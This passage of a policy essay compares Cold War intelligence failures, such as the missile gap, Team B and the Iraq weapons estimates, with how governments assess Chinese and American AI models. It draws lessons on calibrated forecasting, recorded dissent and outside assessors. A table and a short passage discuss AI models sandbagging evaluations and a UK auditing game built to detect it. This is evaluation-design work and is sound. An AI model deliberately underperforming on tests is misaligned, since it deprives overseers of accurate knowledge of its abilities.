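| Testing and intelligence agencies | Little urgency to fund them | A stronger case for bigger budgets | Bigger budgets, and blame if they gave no warning |
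| Chip sellers | Sales to China look less risky | Export controls look ineffective | Export controls look pointless |
| Supporters of export controls | The controls are working | The loopholes need closing | The controls came too late or were too weak |
| Opponents of export controls | The United States can afford to sell | The controls have failed | The controls pushed China to build its own industry |

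The size of the gap between US and Chinese models cannot settle the argument over export controls, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

Chinese developers have a financial interest in seeming close to the frontier. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, and the company was planning a second listing in Shanghai. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch AI's index, which combines several benchmarks, put GLM-5.3 more than six months behind.

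### Is this another missile gap?

Some press coverage of Chinese models merits comparison with past intelligence failures. In June 2026 ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) cited researchers who had claimed only that GLM-5.2 equalled Anthropic's Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. Nine days later CAISI published results for the harder task of turning a flaw into an attack, in which GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. These results show that the headline was wrong, but the researchers may still have been right, because finding bugs and exploiting them are different skills.

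Estimates of chips and unreleased models also resemble the missile estimates, because they are based on limited evidence and depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

The label is misleading for published models. In 1960, American analysts had found no operational Soviet missile site outside the test range, and they argued about what that meant. Analysts today have the Chinese models themselves, which several teams with different employers and interests have tested. Their estimates for hacking differ by only a few months, whereas the agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force many times over.

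The political pressure is also different. In the late 1950s, it came mainly from people who claimed that the United States was falling behind. The Commerce Department has mostly publicized an American lead, so it is more likely to err through complacency, although the House committees now push it toward alarm.

The largest difference between Soviet missiles and Chinese AI models is what happens after they are built. A Soviet missile stayed under Soviet control, and its importance depended on how many missiles each side had. When Z.ai publishes a model, criminals and foreign governments can copy it as easily as American researchers can. A better American model helps a bank defend itself against attackers using GLM-5.3 only if the bank can use it to repair its systems before they attack.

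## What governments changed after the failures

Governments usually respond to an intelligence failure by changing how they make estimates, and sometimes they start erring in the opposite direction. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) calls this "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for missing a threat becomes quicker to raise alarms, and one blamed for a false alarm becomes slower. Neither change makes the agency better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

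American analysts appear to have overcorrected after two failures. They overestimated the Soviet missile force during the missile gap, then forecast too few missiles afterwards. In 1991 they discovered that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and in 2002 they overestimated it. The evidence that the first error led to the second is much stronger for Iraq than for the Soviet missiles.

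### From too many missiles to too few

Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and later joined the State Department, compared the forecasts of the 1960s with what the Soviet Union built. The figures below, from his *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, count intercontinental missile launchers.

| Year of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
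| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The October 1963 estimate was right about the next two years and too low only for later ones. Satellites could photograph launchers under construction, but they could not show what Soviet leaders would order next. The timing does not support the idea that embarrassment over the missile gap led analysts to lower their forecasts, because the estimates were still somewhat too high in September 1961 and July 1962, when the embarrassment was freshest.

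Garthoff blames the low forecasts on a mistaken assumption about what Soviet leaders wanted. Analysts thought a few hundred protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack, so they expected the Soviet Union to stop there, although the United States had already chosen to build more than 1,000 for the same purpose. Even the Air Force, which had given the highest figures during the missile gap, forecast only 600–900 in its 1964 dissent. Overestimating Soviet missiles during the missile gap may have made low figures easier to accept, but there is little direct evidence of this.

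The low forecasts helped bring about the next correction, a 1976 exercise in which outside critics wrote a rival estimate. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended the exercise, argued that the official estimates had been out of touch with reality for ten years in a row. But officials had wanted rival estimates for other reasons too. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes a 1966 proposal for a group of "inside and outside experts" to reconsider Soviet intentions before the United States decided whether to build missile defences. A White House aide dismissed it as "another Gaither panel", a reference to a 1957 group that had greatly overestimated Soviet forces. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted evidence of a new Soviet threat to justify its own missile defences, and the Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, pressed the agencies to find that a Soviet missile carried several independently aimed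 warheads, though it did not.

### Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, then head of the CIA, resisted it with the support of all the intelligence agencies. His successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes how the exercise worked. Three outside panels, together called Team B, received the same data as the government's analysts, who were already writing the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. One panel studied missile accuracy, another studied air defences, and the third studied Soviet objectives. Team B and the government's analysts wrote separately, then met three times to argue over their drafts.

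Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present on 18 August and records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. The panel represented only one segment of expert opinion, and the Senate committee concluded that this had predetermined the result. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Someone also leaked the panel's conclusions to the press.

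The panel's report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), argued that the official estimates understated the Soviet threat. Garthoff later checked its claims.

| Team B's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile missile defence system | It did not |
| It might upgrade its SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It did not |
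| The civilian economy would not restrain military programmes | Growth in military spending had just slowed to about 2 per cent a year |
| Within ten years it might feel strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking disarmament |

Team B also treated a lack of evidence as ominous. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them. This could only have made such a programme less likely, and none appeared.

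The technical panels had a better reputation. The Senate committee called their discussions the most rewarding part of the exercise, but it examined only the procedure and declined to judge which side was correct. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) later checked the missile accuracy figures against Soviet archives. Before the exercise, American agencies thought that half the warheads from a new Soviet missile would land within about 470 metres of the target. One of the panels argued for a smaller figure, and afterwards the agencies generally assumed 400 metres. The true figure was 650–700 metres, so the revision made the estimate worse.

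The difference mattered because a warhead's power to destroy a protected silo falls roughly with the square of its miss distance. Assuming a miss distance of 400 metres when it was actually 700 overstated that power about threefold. Such estimates added to fears of a "window of vulnerability", in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. Podvig and Garthoff disagree about how much Team B was to blame. Garthoff attributes the later estimates to new missile tests rather than to Team B's arguments.

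Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members. He argued that it made sense to choose people who disagreed with earlier estimates if the aim was to find out why those estimates had been wrong, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited sceptics of the missile gap. This is a good reason to recruit critics, but it doesn't justify choosing only critics who agree with one another. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the panel's diagnosis and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes it identified, such as studying each of an adversary's weapons in isolation. Team B may have been right about those mistakes, but its own forecasts were worse than the ones it criticised.

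### What the agencies learned from Iraq in 1991

When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later uncovered more than 20, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Iraq had also been enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Few Western analysts had thought to look for this method, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient.

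In the October 2002 estimate, analysts judged that they were seeing only part of Iraq's weapons effort and wrote that revelations after the Gulf War "starkly demonstrate" how hard Iraq had worked to deny information. No comparable statement connects the missile gap to the low forecasts of the 1960s.

The aluminium tubes changed the majority's view in 2002, and the memory of the 1991 discovery made that change easier to accept. The memory alone does not explain the 2002 judgment, because the agencies also had it in December 2000, when they still judged that Iraq had taken no major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts knew the same history and dissented in 2002.

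Analysts came to think inspections in Iraq were less likely to detect hidden weapons work, so an inspection that found nothing reassured them less. Their doubt was reasonable for inspections before 1991, when inspectors had visited only the sites Iraq declared, but less so after UN teams had spent most of a decade finding and dismantling what Iraq had hidden.

### The standards adopted after 2004

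In December 2004, Congress passed an intelligence reform law that created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The law also required someone to be responsible for the quality of analysis and for making sure agencies considered alternative explanations. In 2007 the Director issued analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which was revised in 2015. The directive requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain why a judgment has changed since the last report.

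The directive also tells analysts how to express uncertainty. In the 2015 version, "likely" means a probability of 55–80 per cent, "very likely" 80–95 per cent and "almost certain" 95–99 per cent. Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst with a single unreliable report may think an event 90 per cent likely but have low confidence in that figure. The directive forbids analysts to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

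The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme was an early test of these reforms. In 2005 the agencies had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. New intelligence reached them in 2007, and according to press reports at the time, they set up a separate team to consider whether Iran had planted it. The heads of the agencies that had collected the information had to assess in writing the strengths and weaknesses of their own sources. The published judgments defined the confidence levels and included a table comparing the new findings with those of 2005.

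The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, but only moderate confidence that the work had not restarted. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme, and the text recorded this. In 2002 the drafters had expressed "high confidence" in claims based on much weaker evidence.

The estimate communicated its main finding badly. A footnote defined the "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, which excluded Iran's declared enrichment plant. Enriching uranium is usually the hardest part of building a bomb, so a reader who saw only that Iran had "halted" its programme could easily have misunderstood how close Iran was to a bomb.

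President Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether the agencies were trying so hard to avoid repeating their mistakes on Iraq that they underestimated Iran. There is limited evidence for this suspicion. The agencies changed their view after receiving new information, and in 2015 the IAEA also concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. But it also found that some work continued until 2009, so the agencies were wise to express less confidence about what happened after the halt.

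### Do stated probabilities help?

Vague language can mislead a reader even when the analysis is sound. *Value of Precision* (2017) describes how American military planners in 1961 gave an invasion of Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success. Their report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The officer who wrote it expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

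Numerical probabilities also let governments measure the accuracy of intelligence forecasts. The best evidence on that accuracy comes from Canada, where Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Barnes had managed the analysts' division. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in internal drafts, and two outside experts later determined whether the event had happened.

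The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074. Someone who forecast the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases.

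The forecasts were also too cautious. Events that analysts called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often, particularly on difficult and important questions. When the researchers used a simple formula to make the forecasts more extreme, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose the formula after seeing the results, so it might improve a new set of forecasts less.

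About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score. Treating them as partly right or unknown raised the average score to only 0.090. A larger objection is that the questions may have been easy, since an analyst can score well by predicting that two countries will not go to war in the next six months. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored. It found no support for the idea that easy questions explained the results, though the same researchers conducted it.

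These results are less relevant to the failures over Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons than they seem. The Canadians scored forecasts of events, whose outcomes usually become known within a year. In 2002, analysts had to judge whether Iraq already had chemical weapons, something nobody outside Iraq could see. Analysts can be good at forecasting elections and still be bad at estimating hidden weapons.

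American intelligence agencies have wanted to score their own work since the early Cold War. *How good is your batting average?* (Marchio 2016) describes studies from that period that checked whether estimates had proved valid. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that whenever trainees asked him for the score, his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing". Researchers still disagree about which methods work best. One study found that a prediction market inside the American agencies, where analysts bet on events, was more accurate than written intelligence reports. But the study had to rely on readers to guess the probabilities those reports implied, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate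 as the market's.

The evidence that people can improve at forecasting is better. In a two-year tournament described in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015), 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Training in probability and work in teams that shared information were both associated with greater accuracy.

A government testing an AI model could use the same approach. It would state the probability that the model has a dangerous ability and, separately, how good the test was, instead of reporting that the model "showed no dangerous ability". Anthropic's rating of "low" for catastrophic risk is almost as vague as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility". Before a model's release, testers could also predict whether anyone will show within six months that it can complete a particular attack. Outsiders can try the attack once the model is public, so many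 of these predictions would be easier to score than an estimate of Iraqi weapons. But attackers could learn what to try from a public score, and developers and testers might choose easy questions to look good.

### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared AI predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters, people with the best records in tournaments like Tetlock's, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

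| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
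| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

These misses are not independent. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether AI would stay on its faster recent trend, and many of his forecasts assumed something between that trend and the older one. That single mistake would have caused misses on several questions. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, though he included several that made him look bad.

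Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favourable picture for a shorter period. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. Forecasters were also close on most of the other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where they were 20 percentage points too low, which is an important error for a government worried about cyberattacks.

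If forecasters raise every AI forecast because the last ones were too low, they may overestimate economic effects, which most of them correctly expected to be small so far. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. An agency that records separate forecasts for mathematics, hacking, biology and employment can correct the ones that were wrong without changing the rest.

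### Source checks and recorded dissent

Curveball's reports spread because each agency assumed that another had checked him. Since then, American standards have required analysts to say where their information came from and how reliable it is. The agencies that supply it must also review their sources before a National Intelligence Estimate goes out. These rules would probably have exposed the lack of checks on Curveball. The weakness of the reviews is that an agency has reasons to defend a source it recruited.

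In AI testing, a test result is the equivalent of an intelligence source. A reader needs to know who ran the test, on which version of the model, with which safeguards and how much computing time, and whether the tester measured the result or copied it from the developer. CAISI did some of this for GLM-5.2 when it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. Testers would also need a way to withdraw a result and tell everyone who had used it. The DIA failed to do this with reports from the fabricator supplied by the Iraqi National Congress. All this takes staff time, and developers may object to publishing details that reveal how their models work.

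A right to record dissent can protect a judgment that officials dislike. In 1969 Laird objected to a paragraph that said the Soviet Union could not feasibly gain the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The CIA's director removed it, but the State Department put it back as a dissent, according to Garthoff, so readers still saw the argument.

Dissent can also become a habit. Garthoff found that for thirty years the Air Force used most of the relevant estimates to repeat its claim that Moscow sought decisive superiority. And if an estimate includes too many views, policymakers can choose whichever they prefer. Dissent is most useful when dissenters explain what evidence would change their minds, as those who argued that Iraq's tubes were for rockets did by citing dimensions that anyone could check.

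For classified AI tests, the government could let the Commerce Department's testing centre attach a signed dissent to the NSA's decision about whether a model is dangerous enough for special review. The public summary should say which agency dissented, because in 2002 readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's centrifuge experts. Officials might object that a public disagreement would help developers contest the decision. They could reduce that risk by keeping the technical details of the dissent secret.

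### Does structured analysis work?

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. The best known is the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations, makes a table with the evidence down one side and the explanations across the top, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation gets little weight. The analyst then tries to reject explanations instead of confirming a favourite, and usually prefers the one with the least evidence against it.

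The method would have helped with Iraq's aluminium tubes if someone had included the fact that they exactly matched an Iraqi rocket. It could also help testers interpret a low score on an AI test.

| Observation | The model lacks the skill | The testers drew it out badly | The model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is low | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The score rises sharply with more computing time | Does not fit | Fits | Possible |
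| The model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind | Does not fit | Possible | Fits |

The low score tells the tester nothing about which explanation is right, so the table directs attention to the other two rows.

Experiments have found little sign that the method makes trained analysts more accurate. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 analysts to judge which of four invented tribes a person belonged to. The problem had a correct set of probabilities. Half the analysts had just learned the method and used it, and the other half worked however they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its answers were slightly less accurate.

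Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts worked much better, cutting the average error by 61 per cent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work from such an experiment and found that trained analysts often skipped steps. In an earlier experiment with 24 participants, Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people without experience in intelligence analysis.

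These were small experiments with short, artificial problems. Analysts may benefit more in real work, where colleagues can inspect the table over several months. The table also shows reviewers which explanations the analyst considered, a benefit the experiments did not measure. But there is no good evidence that requiring the method would make AI assessments more accurate. There is better evidence for averaging independent probability estimates from several testers, provided they have not all relied on the same test.

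### Rival teams and outside assessors

Team B shows what a rival team for AI testing should avoid. The Senate committee recommended that outside panels represent a broad range of views and that whoever commissions them supervise them more closely. A rival AI team would also need its own access to the model and freedom to choose different tests. In UK AISI's auditing game, one team hid sandbagging models and another tried to find them. This had the further advantage that the second team's conclusions could be checked against a known answer, whereas no experiment could quickly test Team B's claims about Soviet intentions.

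The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes permanent outside assessors for the classified review that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the head of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is equipped to catch an error. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres to check the work. These centres are non-profits that do long-term research for the government under contract. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

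The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict work for other customers, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria a company must meet to become a "trusted partner" with early access to new models.

She accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this "manageable" because the centres already have contracts and facilities. That is plausible for buildings and security clearances, but less so for the computing time that thorough tests require, or for staff who can test frontier models, whom AI companies also want to hire. Time may be the tighter limit, because the government has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. If the centre spent ten of those days checking the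 agencies' results, the agencies would have to finish their tests in twenty. The centre could work in parallel with the agencies, but it would then be running a second test rather than reviewing theirs.

The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay them. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed and trust. But a centre that gets most of its income from the department may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. Appointing at least one centre with a different sponsor, such as an Energy Department laboratory, would reduce this problem.

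The dispute over Iraq's tubes suggests that the proposal would also need to give an outside assessor of AI models the right to put its disagreement before the people making the decision, and eventually before Congress. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federally funded centre of this kind, told the CIA that the tubes would make poor centrifuges, and Energy Department specialists argued that they were meant for rockets. The government had competent, independent advice, but most of the agencies voted against it.
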